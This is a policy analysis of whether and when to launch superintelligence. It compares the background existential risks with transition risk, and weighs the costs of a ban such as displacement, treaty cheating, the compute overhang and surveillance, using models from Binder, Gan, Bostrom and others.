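Suppose safety research lowers *p* by a proportion *r* each year. Waiting slightly longer then reduces the catastrophe probability at a rate of *r* × *p*. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard, which costs *h* × (1 − *p*), since dying during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain exceeds the cost, so the best time to launch is when they are equal:

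p / (1 − p) = h / r

With a background hazard *h* of 0.1% a year, safety progress *r* of 5% a year and an initial catastrophe probability *p* of 20%, *h*/*r* is 0.02. Humanity should therefore launch superintelligence when *p* has fallen to about 2%, which takes about 46 years. The table shows the results for other waiting times.

| Launch date | Chance of surviving the wait | Catastrophe probability at launch | Overall chance of survival |
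|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| After 46 years | 95.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| After 50 years | 95.1% | 1.6% | 93.6% |
| After 100 years | 90.5% | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| After 223 years | 80% | Almost 0 | 80% |
| Never | 0 in the long run | – | 0 in the long run |

A 50-year ban is practically as good as the ideal wait, and even a 200-year ban is better than launching today. A ban would have to last much longer than that to be worse than launching today.

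The ideal wait depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that researchers have never measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. In Gan's main scenario, based on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. At that pace, the ideal wait in the example would be about two years, compared with 72 years if safety research lowered the risk by 2% a year. If research achieved nothing, the rule would favor launching at once however dangerous the system was, because a constant hazard would eventually end humanity anyway.

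Decision-makers would also use different values of *h*. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might use its own yearly risk of 1% instead of humanity's 0.1%. It would then be willing to launch once the probability of catastrophe fell to 17%. (Many old people face a yearly risk of dying well above 1%, so they have an even stronger reason to hurry.) Safety research could therefore backfire. If it lowered the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 15%, that government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the probability fell to 2%.

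### How large the other risks are

The best-supported estimates concern natural risks, because humanity has a long record of surviving them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) based their estimate on the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our species would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower. The same reasoning applied to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the cumulative risk of extinction from natural hazards would take about 194,000 years to reach 20%.

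The method doesn't work for dangers our ancestors never faced, so estimates of human-made risks rely on judgment. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. His figures include a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction, and they account for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower figures from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular threats. They first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. The table shows their median forecasts of extinction, which the organizers defined as the world's population falling below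 5,000.

| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Other and unforeseen human-made dangers | About 5% | – | – |
| All causes | About 17% | 1% | 6% |

All three columns have AI as the largest single threat. Supporters of a ban often go further and say that AI is more dangerous than everything else combined. Ord's figures agree, but only just, since his estimates for all the other threats add up to about 9%. The superforecasters' figures may not agree. They put AI far above pandemics and nuclear war, but their total of 1% leaves room for other causes to outweigh AI. (Medians don't add up neatly, so it is hard to be sure.)

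The ranking also changes for disasters short of extinction. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI about 2%. Applied to today's population, their figures imply at least 39 million expected deaths from nuclear war and 46 million from AI. The two threats are therefore similar in size for someone who mainly cares about people alive now, and a superintelligence that could actually prevent nuclear war would have considerable value.

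More recent forecasts deal with large disasters rather than extinction. In the institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance.

These disagreements greatly affect the ideal wait. Ord's non-AI risks come to roughly 0.09% a year, close to the 0.1% in the worked example, which gave a wait of 46 years. The superforecasters' figures imply a background hazard of about 0.01% a year, which doubles the wait to 92 years. If only natural risks are counted, the wait would be about 180 years.

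### What a year's delay would change

Most of Ord's estimate for the century comes from technologies that he expects people to develop later, so it differs from the yearly hazard today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) separates the two. On Ord's figures, the state risks that already exist, such as nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters, total only about 0.003% a year.

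McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these state risks were the only other danger, humanity could wait a thousand years and face about a 3% chance of existential catastrophe from them.

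Risks from other new technologies make a long delay much more dangerous. McAleese combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, into a total risk of about 8% this century, nearly as high as the 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help people survive these other dangers, but if it came last, they would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI.

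This favors launching early, but doing so leaves less time for safety research. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, roughly a twelfth of the one point McAleese thinks a year of research would remove. McAleese therefore expects that another year's delay might still help, but that a delay of several centuries probably would not. The one-point figure is a guess, but it would have to be more than ten times too high to reverse the conclusion about a single year.

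McAleese would rather change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments could slow work on dangerous ones, including superintelligence, while speeding up protective ones such as vaccines. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It would require a lot of cooperation, but so would a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

### Whether faster progress makes humanity safer

Binder treats the background hazard as fixed, but economic growth may change it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) models an economy in which producing consumer goods creates danger and spending on safety reduces it. At first people mostly want more goods. As they get richer, they value survival more, as in Jones's models, and so spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, following a Kuznets curve, a pattern economists have also proposed for pollution.

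On this view, humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for adequate protection. Faster growth would increase the danger for a while but end the period sooner. But in Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger rises too steeply as the economy grows and safety research quickly becomes less productive.

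Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a later paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a simpler argument. Suppose the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The risk at each stage then grows with the time humanity spends there, and moving through it twice as fast roughly halves the risk. A stage with a hazard of 0.1% a year carries a 9.5% chance of catastrophe if it lasts a century and 4.9% if it lasts 50 years. If progress stopped, the hazard would continue forever and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Even going back to a safer time would not help for long. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a world returned to 1924 might be safer at first, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

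Some writers have used this research to oppose any slowing of AI. James Pethokoukis's article *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the 2024 paper and concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

The paper gives much less support to the case against a ban on superintelligence. Other technology, including medicine and disease surveillance, could keep advancing under such a ban, as could the economy, so humanity would not be stuck at today's level of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns a balanced acceleration of everything that affects risk. They accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well be safer than speeding up or slowing down both, and they say their results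 are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

Their results are also weaker for the kind of danger that superintelligence poses. When the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from having it, they find that faster progress can raise, lower or not affect the total risk. The effect depends partly on whether running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. If all the danger came from developing new technologies, stopping development completely would be the safest choice.

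The paper has changed since then, but this limitation remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state in the abstract of their December revision that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". In the revised text, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they still allow that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding the most advanced experiments. They add that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. Gan describes the latest version that Leigh cites, from January 5, 2026, as separating risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress.

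Critics have also questioned whether greater wealth would bring safety. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that the worst dangers probably come from new technology rather than consumption. In that case, people could consume less without becoming much safer. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, argued that governments build dangerous weapons because they compete with one another, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, built most of their nuclear weapons while their citizens were getting richer.

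### How supporters of a ban answer

Supporters of a ban can reply that AI adds to the dangers it is supposed to reduce. Leigh cites research suggesting that language models make expert biological knowledge easier to obtain and that specialized design tools make it easier to engineer a pathogen. He also cites a review that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. Leigh concludes that attackers were limited mainly by their ability, which AI might increase. AI is also making cyberattacks easier, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

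In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Tests in 2025 suggested that one model already could.

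But this reply also creates a difficulty for supporters of a ban, because the systems that have raised biological risk so far fall well short of superintelligence, and many would stay legal. Gan makes a similar distinction about the dangers of AI itself: a pause stops the danger of advancing to stronger models, but not the danger from models already in use. A ban on superintelligence alone could leave the world with AI that helps attackers but without the more powerful AI that might help defenders. The precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill might reduce this problem, depending on how widely it applies.

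The stronger reply is that people can reduce the background hazard without superintelligence. Leigh lists several defenses against engineered pandemics, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater, and developing vaccine methods that work for many diseases. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that mandatory DNA screening and tighter safeguards on AI models would bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. Experts in the nuclear survey thought that six policies together could roughly halve the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Astronomers have already reduced the danger from asteroids by finding and tracking most of the largest ones nearby.

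Ordinary science may help reduce other catastrophic risks, though the evidence is limited. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives roughly even odds that faster science can reduce existential risk, and recommends treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals. If that is right, governments can improve protection against pandemics without accelerating AI.

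Still, governments have known about many of these measures for years and have been slow to adopt them. Leigh argues that this is because every country benefits when one pays for protection, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others, and because voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster. A superintelligence might make protection much cheaper, but it would not remove these incentives unless governments also gave it authority over these decisions.

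### What a permanent ban and a 50-year ban would each have to survive

The argument works against a permanent ban only if the background hazard does not fall toward zero without superintelligence. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and better institutions and narrow tools reduce it by 1% annually, the total risk over all future time is only 9.5%. Humanity would then have a 90.5% chance of survival under a permanent ban, compared with 80% for launching today in Binder's example. Waiting about 58 years and then launching would still be better, at 94.6%. Under these assumptions, the argument remains a good reason to leave room for a later launch, but it does not show that a permanent ban is worse than launching immediately.

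The argument also requires that superintelligence would reduce the hazard and keep it low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models the opposite possibility, in which AI does nothing to reduce existential risks and the faster growth it brings raises the yearly chance of extinction. The case for a launch is also weaker if superintelligence would reduce the hazard only partly. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, civilization would last 1,000 years on average. If superintelligence halved the hazard, that would rise to 2,000 years, so launching would increase civilization's expected lifespan only if the chance of the launch causing a catastrophe was below 50%. Launching would gain nothing if the hazard stayed the same.

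A critic of the ban must also assume that it would last for centuries, because the background risk would take that long to add up to more than a large transition risk. Most of the people exposed to that background risk have not been born yet. How much their survival should count is an ethical question, and giving it great weight can also favor delaying superintelligence. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes existential catastrophe less likely.

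The premises needed to reject a 50-year ban are harder to defend, at least if survival is the only aim and enforcement creates no new dangers. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 5% a year, launching now is better only if the catastrophe probability today is below about 5.3%. If that probability is 20%, launching now is better only if the background hazard is above 0.41% a year, or about 34% a century, which is nearly four times Ord's total for everything except AI. Even if all the new-technology risk that McAleese takes from Ord fell within those 50 years, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% for launching today.

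The superforecasters' figures make the choice much closer. With their lower background hazard, a 50-year ban improves humanity's chances only if launching superintelligence today would have more than about a 0.4% chance of causing extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but their figure for a launch today would presumably be higher, because the 0.38% allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then.

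A 50-year ban also has to allow the experiments that safety research needs. If the probability of catastrophe were still 20% when the ban ended, humanity's overall chance of survival would have fallen from 80% to 76%.

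## Counting the risks a ban would create

The survival figures so far exclude any dangers a ban would create. Nobody has tried to ban superintelligence, but economists have measured the effects of Germany's exit from nuclear power, another feared technology.

### A measured case from Germany

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) describes how he and two colleagues estimated the effects. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and grid limits. They then compared a case with the closures to one in which the reactors kept running.

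Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the nuclear power Germany lost. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people. Their earlier working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. To offset those deaths, the closures would have had to prevent an accident that killed 10,000 people about every nine years. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

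New wind, solar and hydroelectric power more than made up for the closed reactors. If the reactors had stayed open, those renewables would have replaced fossil fuels instead, and Germany would have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity. Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study was too narrow. He said everyone already knew that coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. The size of the harm is also uncertain. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimated 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, which the working paper's annual rate would reach in just over five years.

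Germany's nuclear phase-out did harm because more dangerous coal plants replaced the reactors. A ban on superintelligence could also do harm if it moved development to more careless people. The evidence for this is much weaker, though, because economists could observe German coal plants and their pollution, while analysts of an AI ban have to rely on models and loose precedents. The ban is also meant to prevent a far larger danger than a reactor accident.

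### Bostrom's list

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He describes how each might happen but gives no probabilities.

Several of these risks could arise even if no government adopted a ban. If campaigners warn of disaster, governments ignore them and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to later warnings. AI companies might unite against their critics and sideline safety researchers. Some campaigners might become violent, and the attention might convince governments that AI is vital to national power and lead them to compete harder. These are risks of campaigning for the Sanders–Casar bill, which is unlikely to pass, more than risks of the ban itself. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign could do good, for example by attracting money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a ban.

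Other risks depend on how governments design the pause. One that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Badly written rules could burden useful applications with paperwork without making anything safer. A pause could also cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over existing resources. Supporters of a ban can reply that existing AI would stay on the market, which should limit the economic damage.

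The risks that could most plausibly cancel a ban's benefits are development moving to other countries, secret or military programs, oppressive enforcement, a sudden jump in capability if the ban ends, and longer exposure to existing AI.

### Would development move to China?

Castro argues that China would continue development despite a US ban. Bostrom argues more broadly that the work could move to a less cooperative country or a less scrupulous developer. The size of this risk depends on how quickly a rival could build superintelligence without American progress to copy.

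Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower does its own research and also copies the leader, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. In a simplified version of the model, the time it needs to catch up, divided by its original lag, is:

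(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If *u* is 3.9, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its lag suggests. A leader could therefore pause for a year without losing its lead.

Gan's scenario begins with AI that fully automates the programming needed to build better AI, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed gets from one to the other in 18 months. Gan does not report what happens if a permanent ban in only the leader's country stops it at the beginning, but the paper's equations imply that the follower would finish after about 48 months, so the ban would delay such AI by two and a half years. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and did all its own research, it would finish after about 20 months, and the delay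 would be less than two months. Castro's argument is therefore stronger the less China depends on copying American work.

Displacement doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous than a race. In Gan's scenario, whose main risk figures come from the AI Futures Project, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader stops permanently and the follower depends mostly on copying, the calculated chance is a little over 60%, because the follower moves more slowly and has more time for safety research.

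However, some limits that a country imposes only on itself backfire in the model. A cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But it raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

Supporters of a ban reply that it has to be international, and both MIRI and the sponsors of the US bill want agreements with other countries. In Carlsmith's hypothetical example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country wins the race, 60% if only your country stops, and 10% if both your country and its rival stop. Your country's ban then lowers the risk if there is more than a 20% chance that the rival also stops. If the rival were more careless and its victory carried a 90% risk, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

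The Sanders–Casar bill would also use export controls, which could slow a rival that refuses to cooperate. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter increases its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving its rate of copying increases it to 14.9. These measures would help a short pause but could not sustain a permanent ban by one country.

Castro also worries that China's government might use its superintelligence to dominate other countries, even if the system harmed nobody by accident. This worry matters most to people who think developers can control superintelligence, because if nobody can control it, it hardly matters which country builds it first.

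### How long could an agreement last?

An international ban gives each country a reason to cheat. Gan illustrates this with a game in which two countries have agreed to pause, using these made-up payoffs for each country:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Your country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Your country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries are better off if both pause than if both advance. But without inspections, each does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, so they race.

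Inspections can change this because a country that discovers cheating can restart its own program. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. To deter cheating, inspectors need a reasonable chance of discovering it before the cheater catches up. If catching up takes *w* months, Gan calculates that they need an average detection rate of 0.383/*w* per month. In the example, each country loses 27 times this rate in points because of the inspections, and no country will accept losing more than the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement.

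The inspections become more expensive because chips keep accumulating during the pause. A secret program that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to overtake the frozen leader:

| Start of secret program | Time needed to catch up | Cost of enough inspections | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| Month 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
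| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.89 months. Halving the price of inspections would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the price would prevent any agreement from starting. If the countries also did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, cooperation would become more valuable to both and could last until month 25.5. Cooperation would end sooner between more equal rivals because they could overtake each other faster.

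The exact dates mean little, since Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration. Even with the cheapest level of inspection that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

For a permanent ban, the mechanism matters more than the dates. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, but under a permanent ban the time needed to catch up would eventually fall toward zero because computing power keeps growing. If a treaty stopped that growth and nobody found better algorithms, the time would stay the same. A permanent treaty therefore needs to either limit computing power or make inspections cheaper as cheating gets faster.

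### Secret programs and military exemptions

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992. Treaties with stronger checks have worked better. Gan cites the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and US-Soviet agreements limiting nuclear weapons.

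AI probably falls between these cases. Large data centers are much easier to find than biological laboratories, but violating an AI ban could bring a far larger reward than producing a banned refrigerant. Accusations of cheating or military enforcement of a treaty could also start a conflict.

Governments might also exempt their own armed forces from a ban. Bostrom expects a national security exemption to move AI work from civilian companies to military projects, which would put more emphasis on destructive uses and have less public oversight. He also thinks the people doing this work might be less competent at making AI safe, and that a leader who controlled it might use it to seize power. These effects are plausible, but he gives no evidence of how likely they are. The secrecy of military projects would at least make it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes.

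The Sanders–Casar ban applies to everyone, but defense officials would have a strong reason to ask for an exception if they suspected a Chinese program. An international ban with effective inspections would weaken that reason, because each government could check that its rivals had stopped. Bostrom accepts that such a ban might avoid much of the danger from military projects. But inspectors would need access to military as well as commercial data centers, and governments would be reluctant to grant it.

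### Enforcement, surveillance and power

The means of enforcing a pause could also outlast the danger that justified them. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could make the world more totalitarian.

Supporters can answer that inspectors would only need to watch a few very large data centers. Training the most advanced AI takes many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips without reading private messages. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material in most countries for decades without turning any of them into a police state.

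This answer is good for the first few years but gets worse with time. If better algorithms halve the required computing power every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, it would halve 15 times in ten years. A system that once needed more than 30,000 chips would then need one, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares would slow this progress by also banning research into better algorithms. But governments would then have to monitor what scientists study and publish. Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the other 2026 paper, that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. Officials would therefore have a lot of discretion over which work to permit. To enforce a permanent ban, governments would have to monitor either more and more computers or researchers, and may end up doing both.

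Governments often keep powers they adopt in an emergency. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

On the other hand, superintelligence could concentrate power far more than a system of chip inspections would. A government that controlled a superintelligence could easily watch everyone and might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers or officials. A ban protects people against that danger for as long as the ban lasts. Someone who mainly fears tyranny therefore has to compare the powers needed to enforce a ban with the powers superintelligence would give its owner.

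### The compute overhang

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause even if nobody uses them to train stronger AI. When the pause ends, developers could make several years' progress very quickly. Bostrom thinks this sudden jump, known as a compute overhang, could be more dangerous than steady progress. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests part of this argument. Gan uses the same 18-month path to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The model includes the state risk of keeping an AI system in use and the step risk of each advance to a more capable one. Gan adds these risks into a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is about 1.386, so the probability is 75%.

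To isolate the effect of computing power, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root, so after a 12-month pause developers have four times the computing power and can do research twice as fast.

A pause at the start of the 18 months adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, because people keep using the current AI for another year. But it later subtracts 0.201, because developers then move through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spend fewer months using each system. In this model, the overhang therefore makes people slightly safer, with the cumulative hazard falling to about 1.213 and the probability of catastrophe to 70.3%.

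Pausing later can raise the total risk, because the AI that stays in use during the pause is more dangerous by then. Its hazard is 0.00235 a month at the start and nearly ten times as high by month 12.8. A year-long pause beginning in month 12.8 therefore adds about 0.27 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts and reduces the hazard afterward by about the same amount. A pause that begins any later raises the total risk.

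The result for early pauses depends heavily on the assumption, which Gan acknowledges, that an advance in capability is equally dangerous whether it happens quickly or slowly. People who worry about an overhang believe that fast advances are worse, because developers have less time to notice a problem. At full speed, advances contribute 0.693 to the hazard, which is half of the total. If the faster progress after an early pause made advances more than 25% riskier, the added hazard would exceed the net saving of 0.173, and the pause would do harm.

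Slowing down can also do harm if nobody uses the extra time well. Gan considers a rule that reduces the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable from 50% to 7.7%. The rule lengthens the 18 months to 30, so developers spend longer with every dangerous system on the way. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Bostrom's worry about regulation that adds costs without reducing danger may therefore be too mild, since such regulation can increase the danger.

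The results are very different if safety research works. At the rate Gan considers most consistent with the AI Futures Project's judgments, a 12-month pause at the start that shifts the freed computing power to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This scenario also requires developers to return to their original pace after the pause, which takes only an eighth of their computing power instead of half. That leaves much more for safety research, so an overhang is dangerous mainly if developers use it to go faster.

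These results apply only partly to a permanent ban, because it has no planned restart and nobody can count on the later savings or a gradual return to development. The overhang matters only if the ban ends through repeal, a treaty's collapse or evasion, which are poor conditions for a careful restart. If computing power kept doubling every six months for five years, it would grow about a thousandfold and research would be 32 times as fast. Under Gan's equations, the 18 months of progress would then take about one month. Growth this fast is unlikely, because a real ban would reduce the demand for chips. But Bostrom describes a worse case, in which a ban holds until people can run dangerous AI on ordinary computers and no government can control it.

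### More years with present-day AI

A ban that covered only superintelligence would leave the dangers of existing AI in place, and those dangers may grow. Bostrom expects systems just short of AGI to raise death rates sooner than they lower them. They could quickly help people make biological weapons or run swarms of armed drones, while new medicines have to go through trials first.

In Gan's scenario, the risk under a permanent ban depends heavily on safety research. The scenario's first system, which can fully automate programming, has a hazard of 0.00235 a month. If that never fell and the ban left the system in use, the accumulated hazard after 49 years would equal that of developing superintelligence at full speed. If safety research instead reduced the hazard by 8.3% a month, the rate Gan uses, the total over all future time would be about 0.027, or a 2.7% chance of catastrophe. Neither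 rate comes from measurement, but the gap between the two results is a strong reason to let researchers keep working on existing systems during a ban.

### Tight bans and leaky bans

Better enforcement reduces some of these risks and increases others:

| Risk | Well-enforced worldwide ban | Leaky ban |
|---|---|---|
| Development moves to less careful countries | Mostly prevented | Persists and may cancel the ban's benefit |
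| Secret and military programs | Small if inspectors can enter military sites | Persist |
| Surveillance and concentrated power | Highest, and grows as AI needs fewer chips | Lower, unless governments respond to cheating with harsher controls |
| Compute overhang | Matters only if the ban ends | Available to anyone who cheats |
| Dangers of present-day AI | Persist | Persist |

Bostrom reaches a similar view of international bans, though tight enforcement also makes him worry more that a ban would become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that the lead would last only a few months.

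Supporters' most general reply is that all these risks are smaller than extinction. This is convincing for a recession, extra paperwork or a discredited campaign. It isn't enough for displacement or a compute overhang, because both could lead to the same catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. For those, the analyst has to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without the ban.

A lasting worldwide tyranny is harder to compare with extinction, since some people would consider it nearly as bad and a few would consider it worse. Suppose a well-enforced ban lowered the chance of extinction by 15 percentage points and raised the chance of such a tyranny by two. The ban would do more harm than good only for someone who thinks the tyranny is more than 7.5 times as bad as extinction. If the ban lowered the chance of extinction by only one point and still raised the chance of tyranny by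 two, it would do more harm than good for anyone who thinks the tyranny is more than half as bad as extinction.

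## Calculating how long it pays to wait

If launching superintelligence is dangerous today and research can make it safer, a government has to decide how long to wait. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a February 2026 working paper, calculates the best launch date for people already alive. Anyone can check the basic formulas by hand and see which assumptions support a short pause, a long one or a permanent ban.

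### Surgery, not Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to launch superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once or add many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a more skillful surgeon, but might die first. Similarly, delaying superintelligence gives safety researchers more time, while people go on dying of age and disease. Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare launching it to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because it suggests that people are safe if they don't play, when everyone alive today will die, mostly within a few decades.

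Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, so he leaves out future generations who may never be born. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. In his basic model, the best option is the one that gives living people the most additional years on average.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching now rather than never depends on how much longer people would live with and without superintelligence. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (about 73 years worldwide) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose, the average person would live about another 1,400 years.

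If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

The alarming 97% figure follows directly from comparing 40 years with 1,400. In an exchange under the paper's online version, Bostrom denied that this calculation makes a 97% risk acceptable. He said it shows only that life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions, and that the simple model leaves out many important factors.

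### Choosing the date

The next model allows a later launch. It has three assumptions:

- Before the launch, each person has a constant yearly hazard of death, *m₀*, of 1/40, or 2.5%.
- A successful launch immediately reduces the hazard to *m₁*, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- The catastrophe probability is *p₀* today and falls steadily with safety research, so that a launch in year *t* has a probability of *p₀*e^(−*rt*).

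If safety research cuts the risk by 10% each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The average person's expected remaining years are then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow success.

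Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer at a rate of *r* × *p*, where *p* is the current risk. It also means that some people die who would have survived a launch, at a rate of *m₀* × (1 − *p*). The time spent waiting is itself worth something, but only *m₁*, or about one part in 1,400 for each year. The best moment to launch is when the gain equals the net cost:

r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

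Solving for the date gives Bostrom's formula:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, launching immediately is best. This rule is nearly the same as Binder's, but it uses an individual's yearly chance of death instead of humanity's, so the waits are much shorter.

With 10% safety progress a year, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. An initial risk of 20% is already close to that, so the best wait is only about eight months. From an initial risk of 50%, it is about 9.4 years. The formula for *E*(*t*) also shows how other dates compare in the 50% case:

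| Launch date | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|
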